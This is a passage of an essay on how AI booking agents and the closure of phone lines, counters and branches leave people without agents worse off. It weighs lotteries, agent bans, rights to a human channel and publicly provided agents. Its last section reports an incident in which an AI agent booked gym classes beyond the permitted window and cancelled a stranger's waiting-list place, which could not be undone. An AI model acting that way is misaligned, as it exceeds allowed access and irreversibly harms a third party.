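In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. After an office closed, the number of people awarded benefits in the area fell by 16% and stayed down. Applications fell by only 10%, so the people who stopped applying were more likely than average to have qualified. The falls were largest among people with little education and low earnings. The main cause seems to have been crowding at the nearest remaining offices, ahead of the longer journey, so a closure may also mean longer waits for people who never used the closed office.

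Neither study tests the first step of the mechanism. Indiana removed its caseworkers to save money and reduce fraud, not because claimants had stopped visiting them. The studies do show that losing access to staff can cost people money they were entitled to, and that the loss falls hardest on people who had little.

### Letters in Denmark

Denmark comes closer to the full sequence. Since November 2014, it has required residents aged 15 and over to receive letters from public authorities in an online mailbox unless they are exempt, for example because of a disability. BBC News reported in March 2025 that 95% of residents used it, and that the number of letters posted had fallen from 1.4 billion a year at the start of the century to 110 million. By then the price of a stamp had risen to 29 kroner, or about £3.35. The increase was only partly due to the fall in volume, because a change in the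 law had also opened the market to competition and ended the exemption from value added tax. PostNord, the state-owned postal company, delivered its last letter at the end of 2025.

People with an exemption still get their official letters in the post, and a private company, dao, now delivers letters throughout the country. But PostNord removed its 1,500 red postboxes. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that people now had to buy postage online or through an app, and either take the letter to a dao shop or pay extra for collection from home. An older Dane who doesn't use the internet can therefore still receive a paper letter but may need help to send one.

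### Bank branches

According to the consumer organisation Which?, British banks closed more than 6,000 branches between January 2015 and mid-2024. The banks usually gave customers' move to online banking as the reason.

In *Are Credit Markets Still Local?* (2019), Hoai-Luu Nguyen studied American bank branches that closed because two banks had merged and no longer needed both of their branches in a neighbourhood. Lending to small businesses nearby fell by $453,000 a year, from about $4.7 million, and stayed lower for up to six years. Beyond about six miles, there was no effect. A small firm with few records presumably depends on a loan officer who knows it, and an online form can't easily replace that officer.

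Mergers caused those closures, so Nguyen's result doesn't show that online customers harm the others. *Bank Competition amid Digital Disruption*, by Erica Jiang, Gloria Yang Yu and Jinyuan Zhang, comes closer to showing this. It studied the spread of fast mobile internet across the United States and found that banks closed branches as the service arrived. It also found that younger customers gained while older ones, who relied more on branches, were worse served. This is good support for the mechanism because the change was in other customers' technology.

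Britain has since restored some of the service it lost by opening banking hubs, which banks share much as the ten councils share a phone line. The Post Office runs a counter where customers of any major bank can pay in and take out cash, and staff from each bank visit on a set day of the week. Since September 2024, large banks have also had to check whether a community would still have enough access to cash before they close a branch, and to fill any significant gaps. The government wants 350 hubs open by 2029. That is few compared with 6,000 branches, and customers may wait up to a week to see someone from their own bank, but a town with a hub has better access to banking than it would if each bank had decided alone.

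### Street taxis in Chinese cities

In 2014 two Chinese apps, Didi Dache and Kuaidi Dache, paid drivers and passengers large subsidies to arrange taxi rides through them. These were the same taxis that people hailed on the street, but an empty one on its way to an app customer now drove past everyone at the kerb. At first this was displacement, as with the clinic's appointments. It became withdrawal when drivers found they could get enough work through the app and stopped cruising for passengers.

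Shanghai responded within months. From March 2014, it banned taxi drivers from using taxi-hailing apps between 7:30 and 9:30 in the morning and between 4:30 and 6:30 in the evening. This gave people without a smartphone a fair chance of getting a taxi at rush hour, but left smartphone users somewhat worse off.

The problem continued after the ban ended. According to the China Internet Network Information Center, about 97 million people aged 60 and over were online in June 2020, less than two fifths of that age group. In November 2020 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to help older people who had trouble with smart technology. The office told local authorities to keep street hailing and telephone booking for taxis, and encouraged ride-hailing companies to add a single large button for ordering a car and to send cars to older customers first. The plan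 also covered cash, hospital appointments and the phone health codes that people had needed to board a bus during the pandemic.

Several measures followed, including a national taxi phone number, 95128, and a simplified version of Didi's app. Nobody seems to have measured how many older people went without a ride before the plan or how many more got one after it, so the case is stronger evidence that governments can notice when a service is withdrawn than that they can restore access to it. The national plan also came more than six years after the first complaints.

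### An energy bill that takes an hour or six weeks

Banks, energy suppliers and phone companies now put AI chatbots between their customers and their staff. Citizens Advice studied the effects in 2026, and its report *Behind digital walls*, which the charity's list *Our Consumer research* dates to 22 September, is probably the source of the findings covered in the press. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* retells The Guardian's account of them. It reports that a customer whose energy bill is wrong can correct it in less than an hour by submitting a meter reading online, while the same correction can take up to six weeks for someone without reliable internet access.

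Six weeks is the slow end of the range, and the average wait could be much shorter, but delay can still do damage. The National Audit Office's *Millions unaware of available support with household bills as debt soars* (2026) attributes an estimated 35% of what customers owe energy companies to the industry's practices, including inaccurate bills.

Almost half of the people who had to use a chatbot found it unhelpful. Among those who struggled to reach a person, 49% reported stress or frustration, 44% waited longer for a solution, 27% felt powerless and 14% gave up. Only one in five adults preferred chatbots to other ways of getting in touch. The charity also found that some internet providers accept only online applications for their cheap tariffs for people on low incomes, so people may already need internet access to apply.

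These percentages cover only people who had trouble, so they don't show how common it is. Customers with good internet access can get stuck with a chatbot too. A third of broadband customers told the National Audit Office that their provider was not easy to contact, and most of them were presumably online.

Citizens Advice estimates that at least 14 million people in the UK are digitally excluded, and its report *What works* (2026) gives a range of 14 to 22 million who face at least one barrier to digital services. Good Things Foundation puts 62% of adults, about 35 million people, in a similar category in *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age*. The totals differ because "barrier" can mean anything from having no connection to lacking confidence. Since about 95% of British adults use the internet, most of the 14 million must be online but struggle there. Good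 Things Foundation also counts 2.2 million adults who depend on others to go online for them.

Young people also struggle with digital government services. Nearly one in five people in a 2026 survey could not use these services without support, according to Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA report reveals barriers to digital government services*, and those aged 18 to 24 reported some of the greatest difficulties. They were more likely to lack a suitable device or a reliable connection. This suggests that withdrawing offline services will still cause problems after today's pensioners have died.

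Citizens Advice's *Access Denied*, a report on the energy market based on 2021 research, expected the number of digitally disadvantaged customers to shrink but a significant minority to remain through the 2020s. It found that some suppliers had launched without a phone line, that service for offline customers was getting worse, and that these customers were much more likely to pay extra for staying with the same supplier. Age UK is less hopeful that the number of people offline will fall. Failing memory and stiff hands can force people offline after decades of using the internet, so some people in every generation may stop using it.

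Customer service can also recover. Citizens Advice announced in a June 2026 press release that service among energy suppliers was improving. This may be because suppliers compete for customers and are watched by a regulator, whereas people who are unhappy with a benefits office can't switch to another provider.

### The institution's AI and the customer's own

Customers with AI agents caused none of this. The chatbots in the Citizens Advice research belong to the companies, and customers can get stuck with one whether or not they have an agent. If customers with and without agents get equally poor service because the company wanted to save on staff, both groups suffer an absolute loss, but neither is disempowered relative to the other.

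It would be different if an institution expected people to bring their own agent. A council might, for instance, reply to every enquiry with forty questions because most residents have agents that can answer them in a second. Only people without agents would then be worse off.

However, one can lead to the other. Suppose a company makes its staff so hard to reach that a customer has to spend an hour getting past three chatbots to speak to a person. An agent can spend that hour for its user. Bob Lindsey's agent, which telephoned two companies for him, could do this today. Once enough customers have agents, fewer of them complain about the wait, and the company has less reason to shorten it. A customer without an agent might then be worse off than when everyone had to wait and was angry about it.

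No essential service seems to have been designed primarily for agents yet. The nearest examples come from shopping. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard set of messages that an agent can use to place an order and pay for it. Some British retailers have also agreed to make their websites easier for Muse to use. These changes add a way to shop without removing existing ones. Some London restaurants, meanwhile, have gone back to using the telephone.

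Agents may also lead offices to close fewer of the existing ways of reaching them than the internet did. Offices had to build websites to serve customers online, and then had to pay for both the websites and the counters. An agent can use a website made for people, so an office can serve both groups with the pages it already has, and keeping those pages doesn't cost more for each person who still uses them by hand. The greater danger is that the pages get worse. If nine in ten visitors are agents that can work through a confusing form, few people will notice that it is confusing, and people without agents will still have to fill it in themselves.

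People are still some way from relying on AI. AdviceUK's poll found that 35% of UK adults had used a tool such as ChatGPT for advice about a problem with money, benefits, housing or the law, and another 35% were open to it. But 81% agreed that AI could not replace a human adviser when a problem was complex or sensitive. If the adviser and the AI tool disagreed, 47% would follow the adviser and 12% the tool. It would therefore be premature for a public office to assume that all its users will bring an agent. Think Digital Partners' *People still want a human touch amid public sector's AI push* (2026) reports that public services are among the places where people most value speaking to a person, although 68% now think that technology makes their lives easier, up from 58% a year before.

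### Could an agent reopen the phone line?

An agent that talks could help some people who lost access to a service when its phone line closed. A man who can't use a website could ring the agent and say that his energy bill is wrong. The agent would ask him for the meter reading, then enter it on the supplier's site for him. The correction might take an hour instead of the six weeks it used to take, and he would need no screen, mouse or mobile data. OpenAI already gave ChatGPT an American phone number in December 2024 that people could ring from a landline, though it only answered questions.

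Agents can also make services more accessible by telephoning an office for someone who can't. If a company handles problems only by phone, a deaf customer could type her request and have an agent make the call, and someone with severe anxiety could avoid having to speak on the phone.

Logging in is likely to be the hard part, as with other agents. In the Digital Poverty Alliance's survey, 58% of people had had trouble logging in to government services. Even an agent that speaks well can't get past a page that sends a code to a phone its user doesn't have. Someone has to set up the account and prove who the caller is, and for people like Sean that may be an overstretched adviser. A supplier could avoid most of this by running the agent itself, since it already holds the customer's account and can ask the questions it has always asked over the phone.

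That would change the figures in the council's table. If software took the simple calls, the council would need fewer staff, and the cost of £43 a call might fall enough for it to keep the line open. Callers with hard problems would still need a person, but a council that has saved most of its phone budget may be tempted to cut the rest. Customers' own agents could also call the line, which could push the cost back up or crowd out human callers, as might happen at a restaurant that takes bookings by phone.

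## Rules that could protect people without agents

A patient who can't get an appointment because a hundred others used agents to book has nobody to sue. None of them did her much harm individually, and they may not have broken any rule. Sharp and colleagues point out that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that build up gradually instead of coming from one clear wrong. Protection will probably have to come from how offices and companies deal with everyone.

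Rules could stop rewarding speed, restrict agents, guarantee a way to reach a person, or give everyone an agent. Each option has drawbacks and could shut out people who manage well enough today. Timing is also difficult because, as Sharp and colleagues note, early rules rest on guesses about a new technology, while late ones have to undo established habits.

### Drawing lots instead of rewarding speed

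The best-tested alternative to first come, first served was developed after the German Foreign Office asked economists for help with resellers, who were charging up to $500 for free consulate appointments in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) explains why checking applicants' names had not stopped the trade. The resellers' software booked appointments under invented names. When a client paid, the software cancelled a booking and rebooked the same appointment in the client's name before anyone else could react. The consulates tried holding cancelled appointments back for a while, but the software still booked them first when they reappeared.

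The economists' alternative, which the version published in 2021, *How to avoid black markets for appointments with online booking systems*, calls a batch system, works as follows:

1. The office offers a batch of appointments and collects requests for a set period, such as a day or a week. It accepts one request per identity.
2. When the period ends, everyone gets an appointment if there are enough. Otherwise a computer draws lots.
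3. The winners must attend under the names on their requests.
4. If somebody cancels, the appointment goes into a later draw.

Suppose *m* appointments attract *n* requests from real people, with *n* larger than *m*. Each person's chance of getting one is *m*/*n*. If a reseller adds *f* requests under invented names, everyone's chance falls to *m*/(*n* + *f*), including that of the reseller's own clients. The reseller gains nothing by winning under an invented name, because it can no longer pass the appointment on. A client who pays therefore has the same chance as someone who applies directly, so there is no reason to pay.

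Both changes are necessary. If speed still counted, people would hire the reseller in advance, knowing they couldn't get an appointment on their own. The reseller would enter the draw many times and sell the appointments it won if winners could transfer them.

The same reasoning applies when an agent requests an appointment only for its user. A request the agent sends in the first second has no better chance than one a woman sends herself on the last evening. She also doesn't need to know when other patients cancel.

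### What happened in the laboratory

Hakimov and colleagues tested both systems on 240 people in Berlin, in groups of five applicants and one reseller. Each round had four appointments, worth between 50 and 100 points to an applicant, and either three or all five applicants wanted one. The reseller could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. The table gives results from the second half of the experiment, after everyone had tried every version.

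| Booking rule | Applicants for four places | Resellers who entered | Applicants' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 37 points |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | 55 points |
| Draw | 5 | 20.5% | 69 points |
| Draw | 3 | 7.5% | 74 points |

When there were five applicants, one always had to miss out. Even counting that person, people gained nearly twice as much under the draw, mainly because they seldom paid a reseller. Some resellers took a while to realize that they could no longer expect to profit. In the first round with a draw and five applicants, 29 of the 40 resellers entered, and in the last only six did. Over the whole experiment, resellers entered such draws 137 times and made a profit twice.

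When demand was high, the draw filled no more appointments than first come, first served. Both systems filled about 90%, because some applicants refused to pay the reseller under first come, first served, and some resellers clogged the draw with invented names. Resale also did little to direct appointments to the people who valued them most, which is the usual economic argument for it. Applicants were ranked from 1 (valued an appointment most) to 5 (valued it least). In rounds where all four appointments went to applicants, the winners' average rank was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 under the draw.

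The experiment involved one reseller per group and no AI agents, so it is better evidence about resellers than about a town where many people use Muse. Even in a draw, agents could give their users an advantage by applying more often. Suppose a clinic holds a draw every day and each request has a 2% chance of success. An agent that applies every day for a month gives its user a 45% chance of an appointment, while someone who remembers to apply on ten of those days has an 18% chance. The clinic could prevent this by carrying unsuccessful requests forward until the person withdraws them.

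A lottery is also a poor way to fill a place that comes free this afternoon, because the next draw may be too late. It also gives no priority to people with greater need. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra tickets to people with urgent needs or long waits, but someone then has to judge whose need is urgent, and an agent might help its user argue that theirs is.

An ordinary waiting list would also make speed less valuable, but it gives people a reason to join before they need anything. Hakimov and colleagues mention Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat had reached 20 years and parents put newborn babies on the list. Agents could put their users on every such list in a city.

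### How long a batch has to last

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed something similar for stock exchanges in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). In their frequent batch auctions, an exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and then matches them all at a single price. The firm in the earlier example, which is offering shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.02, has until the end of the batch to withdraw its offer. If it doesn't, the other firms must outbid each other for the shares, which pushes the price towards £10.02, so no firm gets a bargain by being first.

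Speed still matters a little. If one firm is faster than another by *d* seconds and each batch lasts *T* seconds, the faster firm gains only from news that arrives in the last *d* seconds of a batch, which is a fraction *d*/*T* of all news. With a lead of 10 millionths of a second and batches of a tenth of a second, the faster firm gains from one piece of news in 10,000.

People need much longer batches than trading programs do. A woman who checks a clinic's page every twelve hours would miss many draws if the clinic held one every hour, but none if it held one a day. Somebody who goes online only at the library on Saturdays needs batches that last a week. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, suggest a week for the French prefectures, the state offices where foreigners apply for residence permits. Longer batches let more people take part, but make everybody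 wait longer for a result.

An exchange sells shares to the highest bidder, but allocating free public appointments that way would defeat their purpose. An appointment office also needs to prevent resale, which an exchange doesn't need to do.

Hagenbach and Kübler list other benefits of draws for prefecture appointments. Applicants no longer all have to log in at midnight on Sunday, when the site may crash. The office learns how many people want an appointment, and unsuccessful applicants get a record of having tried. The record matters because people in France who can't get an appointment may go to court, but must show that they tried repeatedly.

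### One person, one entry

A draw fails if some people can enter many times. Suppose a restaurant draws lots for 50 tables among 500 people, so each has a 10% chance. Now suppose 25 of them have their agents enter 20 times each, under different email addresses. The draw then has 975 entries. The 475 people who entered once have a 5.1% chance, while each of the 25 has about a 65% chance of at least one table. Together, those 25 can expect to win more than half of the tables.

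According to Hagenbach and Kübler, the organisers of some big sporting events draw lots for tickets but can't reliably check names at the gate, so touts flood the draw with entries and resell the tickets they win. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) likewise describes the batch system as unlikely to work for major concerts and sports matches, and better suited to public offices and train tickets.

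Checking identity only when people arrive stops resale, but an invented applicant can still win an appointment, which then goes to waste. In the Berlin experiment, when resellers entered the draw with five applicants, they tried to block it with ten or more requests 41% of the time. To prevent this, an office has to verify identities before the draw.

Identity checks can exclude people who are entitled to an appointment. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government warned that tighter control of prefecture bookings could hurt people who struggle online and foreigners without legal status, who may have difficulty proving who they are. Some of them need the appointment to get papers. A check that works only through a phone app also excludes people without a smartphone, many of whom have no agent either.

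*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares a shop that insists on identifying every customer with American laws that once required free Black people to carry papers, and with voter identification rules that US courts have found discriminatory. The comparison is weak for a dentist, who needs to know who each patient is. It is stronger for a seller who needs a customer's name only to keep agents out.

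Offices can limit the damage by tying each entry in a draw to a number they already hold, such as a patient's or a learner driver's, and by letting staff enter people who come to the counter. Neither method works for a restaurant with new customers every night. It could ask for a bank card, but that would exclude people without one and give several entries to people with several cards.

### Laws against bots and resale

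Laws against bots mostly target ticket resellers, so they do little about an agent that books one place for its user. The US BOTS Act covers tickets for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to appointments at a clinic or tables at a twelve-seat restaurant. An agent that buys one ticket without bypassing the seller's controls would probably comply with the Act, however fast it is.

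A New York State law that took effect in 2025 bans websites from listing restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement. This restrains resellers, but it doesn't cover agents that book tables for their own users, because those agents don't list reservations. In 2019, California passed a law against reselling driving licence appointments. Hagenbach and Kübler report that it failed to stop the trade because resellers claimed to be selling a service to drivers, not the appointment itself.

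The same distinction will be hard to draw with agents. A daughter who books for her mother, a charity that books for its clients and a company that charges €100 all act for someone else. A ban on paid help would apply to good immigration advisers as well as touts. When the government replied, French law had no specific rules on booking a prefecture appointment for another person.

Changing the booking system can work better than banning resale. The prefecture of Seine-Saint-Denis, near Paris, offers about 4,000 appointments a week. It changed its booking system after people began capturing appointments in late 2024. According to a later government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the changes stopped the resale but lengthened the wait. The government did not specify how much longer people waited, so it is unclear whether those without money or software gained overall.

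### Can a website refuse someone's agent?

A booking site or shop can also ban agents itself, and American law mostly allows this. Pattison and colleagues describe three legal grounds: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (an anti-hacking law), the contract that users accept when they open an account, and trespass, an old doctrine about interfering with other people's property.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a dispute over software that copied public profiles, the Ninth Circuit found that opening pages anyone can see without logging in is not unauthorised access under the hacking law. But the case also upheld a platform's right to forbid automated access in its terms. In 2000, a court used trespass law to stop a company from sending software to eBay whose requests made up about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. Three years later, California's supreme court rejected a similar claim by Intel over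 mass emails because they had not harmed Intel's computers.

Most errands require the user to log in, which makes *Amazon v. Perplexity* the most important case for agents so far. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Pattison and colleagues think a standard is forming under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the site. If that standard lasts, a customer's consent alone won't be enough to let her agent into her account.

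Pattison and colleagues argue for the opposite presumption, that anyone who may use a service themselves should normally be able to send an agent, just as they may choose their own browser. A site could still restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers, if no milder measure would work and the restriction did more good than harm. Platforms told them that an agent answering one query can cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. But they reject bans that lock customers in or steer them towards the site's own agent. They consider the AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, close to their own approach.

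Their examples of good reasons for a restriction don't include fairness to other customers who want the same scarce place. The test could still cover it, since losing a medical appointment is a concrete harm. A clinic that could assign appointments by lottery would then have trouble justifying a ban on agents, because the lottery protects the same patients and lets everyone keep their agents.

### Whom a ban protects

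In November 2026 United Airlines announced that it was blocking AI agents from booking flights for customers. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told the travel magazine Afar that airlines lose the chance to sell better seats and extra services when an agent completes the booking. They also risk losing their direct relationship with the customer. The reasons Afar gives have little to do with passengers who book by hand.

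The block might still help other passengers. Afar mentions industry reports that automated searches can tie up seats. Agents that cancel and rebook whenever a fare drops could also raise everyone's fares. But ordinary tools such as Kayak already watch for price drops, so a traveller can do much the same without an agent. Few people seem to want an agent to book for them anyway. In a survey Afar cites, only 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let one buy a ticket on its own.

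An effective ban helps someone without an agent if she and the agent's user want the same scarce thing. Otherwise it mostly helps the seller, and it could even raise the prices she pays by stopping other people's agents from pushing them down. United's block is less likely to do this than a ban on price comparison would be, because people can still compare fares elsewhere.

A ban that sites can't enforce may make the contest less fair. Agents that identify themselves would stay away, while those that pass as human would keep booking tables. People without agents would gain only a little, and the people using the least honest software would gain the most. Bans also shut out people who use an agent because a disability makes the website hard to use, or because they can't read its language.

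Delta and Southwest let approved agents help travellers find or book flights, but the traveller must sign in and finish the purchase with the airline. If a clinic had a similar rule, an agent couldn't book an appointment while its user slept. The user would still hear about a cancellation sooner than a patient who checks twice a day, so the rule would reduce the advantage of having an agent but not remove it.

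Mukherjee and Chang raise a different objection to bans. An agent designed for privacy can shop without revealing who its user is, which stops a shop from setting prices by postcode or guessed race. They think current American law probably lets retailers refuse such agents, and they expect many to do so because customer data is valuable. They predict that profiling would then fall on the people who remain visible, including those who can't afford an agent. A ban would put everyone back in the same position by exposing agent users again, but it wouldn't help people without agents. So far the argument is mostly theoretical, because common agents such as Muse often log in to their users' accounts.

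### A right to reach a person

The direct remedy for people who can't use a website at all is a legal right to a phone line, a counter or a paper form, since rules about queues don't help them. Since June 2026, European Union rules have given people who buy financial services online the right to ask for a person when the company uses a chatbot. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that requires large companies to let customers speak to a person and to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. Companies had a year to comply, so it is too early to judge the effect.

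The time limit matters because a right to telephone is worth little if nobody answers. A phone line can also protect people from rising standards of writing, because a clerk asks the questions and fills in the form, so the caller doesn't need to be able to write a polished letter.

France has had longer to test such a right. Its rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2020), reported that foreigners often had to log in every day for weeks or months to get a prefecture appointment. Some who had all their documents ready lost their legal status or remained without it. In June 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the state could require online applications for residence permits only if it kept an alternative for people who could not apply online. The Syndicat des avocats de France (2023), a lawyers' union, says prefectures must also offer more than one way to book an in-person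 appointment.

The right has been hard to enforce. A court ruled on the Seine-Maritime prefecture's practices in February 2021, but according to the union's June 2023 list, the prefecture still made people use online services to request renewals at the counter, though it accepted first applications by post. An applicant who can't use a website will probably also find it hard to sue a prefecture.

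Complaints to the ombudsman about foreigners' rights have since grown from 10% of all complaints in 2019 to 41% in 2025, according to the Défenseur des droits (2026). Their number rose by more than 600%, largely because of trouble reaching prefectures and delays in handling applications. This doesn't show that the right was useless, since access might have been worse without it, and people may also have learned where to complain.

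French residence permit figures suggest that a right to be heard can't make up for too few staff. According to an instruction from France's Ministère de l'Intérieur (2026), the number of valid residence permits and provisional documents grew by 57% in ten years, while the number of staff who handle them grew by 35%, which left about 16% more documents per employee. The average renewal took 117 days in 2025, more than twice the official target of 55. Allocating appointments differently, whether first come, first served, by lottery or by telephone, would not have closed that gap without more staff or less work per permit.

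Where places are scarce, some also need to be reserved for people who book by phone. Otherwise, they may all be taken online before a caller gets through. Suppose 150 of a clinic's 1,000 patients book by phone and the clinic keeps 15 of its 100 appointments for them. Callers and website users then have the same 10% chance on average. If another 300 patients have agents phone as well, 450 callers compete for the 15 places, and a caller's chance falls to about 3%.

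The clinic could give out the reserved places only at the counter, but that excludes people who live far away or can't leave home. It could keep them for patients listed as unable to book online, so somebody would have to decide who qualifies. It could also hold a single draw and let people enter by phone. This would give phone entries the same chance as online ones without needing a quota, and nobody would gain by phoning first. The clinic would still have to pay someone to answer the phone, although it could share the cost with others, as British banks do with their hubs.

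### An agent for everyone

The obvious remedy for people who lose out because they have no agent is to give them one. Sharp and colleagues discuss an idea they call universal basic agency. Under this idea, every citizen is owed access to an agent because it is what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something useful to people whatever they want from life. Everyone would have to be able to use an agent good enough to make a real difference, so a free download would not be enough. Some people could still have better agents, or more of them.

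Mukherjee and Chang make a similar case for privacy-protecting agents, which they compare with legal aid, free internet access in public libraries and the subsidies that help poor households pay for a telephone. A government could provide the agents, subsidise them or require large platforms to offer them free.

The American telephone subsidy, Lifeline, takes up to $9.25 a month off a bill, less than a tenth of the price of Dots. Buying Dots for ten million people would cost $12 billion a year at its list price. Since Muse is already free for most uses in the United States, a subsidy there would mainly buy people a better agent. A better agent could matter in bargaining, where weaker agents have got worse prices for their users, but would probably matter less for everyday chores.

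Libraries offer help from a trained person, which a subsidy doesn't. That help may matter more than money to people who lack skill or trust.

If legal aid is the model, the agent should be independent of the government, because a legal aid lawyer can take the government to court. An agent run by the benefits office might fill in the office's forms well but be less likely to appeal against its decisions. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single public provider could also leave the government dependent on one supplier and weaken competition. Paying for a choice of private agents reduces that risk, but the companies that make them have their own interests, such as earning a share of each sale.

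Governments have begun with agents for their own services. In September 2025, Ukraine launched Diia.AI, an assistant that lets people request an official income certificate in a chat. The British government announced in January 2026 that it would work with Anthropic on an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, starting with help for people looking for work. Such assistants may make official procedures easier, but they fall short of universal basic agency because neither was intended to help people argue with an energy company or find a dental appointment that someone else has cancelled.

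### More refunds, but no more appointments

Giving everyone an agent would return the clinic's patients to the odds they had before anyone used one, because agents can't create appointments. That would help people who had lost their chance to the early users, but a lottery could give the same odds for much less money.

Claims are different, because one person's refund or benefit usually doesn't prevent another's. Shin and colleagues' findings on financial complaints suggest that AI can help people with claims.

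If a benefit has a fixed budget, extra claims shrink the payments or exhaust the fund, so people compete for the money again. Companies may raise prices to recover the cost of refunds. If every citizen's agent sends a long, well-argued letter, offices may come to expect one, which would raise the standard for anyone who still writes without an agent. Where an office already knows that someone is entitled to money, it can avoid these problems by paying without waiting for a claim.

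Some people will refuse an agent even if it is free, and others won't be able to use one. A government that has paid for everyone to have an agent might see less reason to keep its counters open for these people. Providing agents to everyone could then speed up the withdrawal of services staffed by humans, unless the law protects those services.

The table sets these remedies against the three ways in which other people's agents can leave someone with less.

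| Remedy | Displacement | Rising standard | Withdrawal | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw with one entry each | Removes the advantage of speed | No effect | No effect, unless people can enter by phone or in person | People who can't prove their identity or can't wait for the draw |
| Ban on agents | Helps if the site can enforce it | Little effect, since AI-written text is hard to detect | May keep ordinary web pages in good order, but restores no counter | People who need an agent because of disability or language |
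| Right to a human channel | Helps if callers can enter the draw or have reserved places | Helps if staff take down the request | Restores or preserves access | People who can't call or visit during opening hours, if other channels shrink to pay for it |
| An agent for everyone | Evens the odds but adds no places | Helps people meet the standard, but may raise it | Helps those who can use an agent, but may encourage closures | People who refuse an agent or can't use one, if counters close |

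## What an agent owes to people other than its user

Clinics, companies and governments would have to carry out most of the remedies above. Developers could also help, by building agents that hold back for the sake of people who aren't their users. Whether they should depends partly on whether an agent wrongs anyone by booking an ordinary appointment for a user who needs it.

If 1,000 people want a clinic's 100 appointments, each has a 10% chance of getting one. One person with an agent that always succeeds lowers everyone else's chance only to 9.9%, but ninety people with such agents lower it to 1.1%. Yet each of the ninety asked for one appointment, and none of their requests looks harmful.

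### The harmless torturers

Parfit invented the best-known case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times a day. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but by evening he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse, so each can claim to have harmed nobody.

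Parfit thinks the torturers still act wrongly, and he offers two explanations. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm alone. Alternatively, effects too small to notice may count as harm, in which case a torturer who adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people has done something as bad as torturing one person.

The second explanation fits booking agents well because their effects are easy to add up. The first person to use an agent goes from a 10% chance of a place to 100%, a gain of 0.9 of a place. The clinic still has only 100 places, so the other 999 people together lose 0.9 of a place. Each of them loses very little, but there is a 90% chance that one of them misses an appointment because of the agent, and nobody will ever find out which one.

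Once a hundred people have agents, adding up each user's effect no longer explains the harm to people without them. Those who search by hand already have no chance, so the 101st agent user takes places only from other agent users. He can wrong the people without agents only by joining a group that together shuts them out. Blaming him for that seems harsh, since he may have got an agent because he had no chance without one.

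Some harms happen all at once, as when a council closes its phone line. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that each act then has a small chance of causing the whole harm. Suppose a line closes once 10,000 residents have stopped using it, and 2,500 others still need it. A resident who stops calling because her agent now deals with the council might be the 10,000th. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, the expected harm of her switch is a quarter of the harm of one person losing the line. Mark Budolfson, also a philosopher, objected in 2019 that large organisations often have enough slack to make one customer's chance of triggering the harm much smaller than this average. A manager who closes the line to meet a budget, for example, may never look at the exact number of calls.

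### Why booking an appointment is not like torture

The torturers make the world worse, but an agent that books an appointment mostly moves it from one patient to another. The user gains the 0.9 of a place that the other patients lose between them. The result is worse overall only if the person who missed out needed the appointment more, or if competing for appointments wastes effort. An agent usually can't compare the patients' needs, because it has a little information about its user's condition and none about anyone else's.

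People also often displace one another without doing anything wrong. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), observes that anyone who wins a competitive examination gains from other people's loss. He thinks the losers have no right to be protected from this loss unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. By that standard, a patient whose agent books one appointment does no more wrong than a patient who stays up all night reloading the booking page.

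But Mill was defending contests that he thought served the general interest, and a race to reload a page doesn't select the patients the clinic has most reason to see. This suggests that the main fault lies with the first-come, first-served rule. The clinic could restore everyone's chance at once by replacing that rule with a lottery, while a patient who gives up her agent loses 0.9 of a place to strangers. That seems too much to ask of her when her rivals keep their agents.

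If all ninety users have the same developer's agent, the developer's contribution is large, because a single decision about how the agent behaves determines what happens to all of them. The ninety would have won nine appointments on average by hand, but they win ninety with the agent, so the developer's decision takes 81 appointments away from other people. The developer may still have good reasons for the decision, but it has to weigh them against that loss.

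### The gym waiting list

An agent can also harm a particular person. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird writes that he wanted help with popular gym classes because he was tired of "refresh roulette". He used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, inside OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to 30 April 2026, but it attracted wide attention only after the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it on 10 August.

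The agent first booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The website showed members the limit, but the software behind it didn't enforce it. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent tried cancelling the first person's place on the list and reported that "it actually went through". This moved Bird up to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The person it had removed would have to rejoin at the back of the list, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

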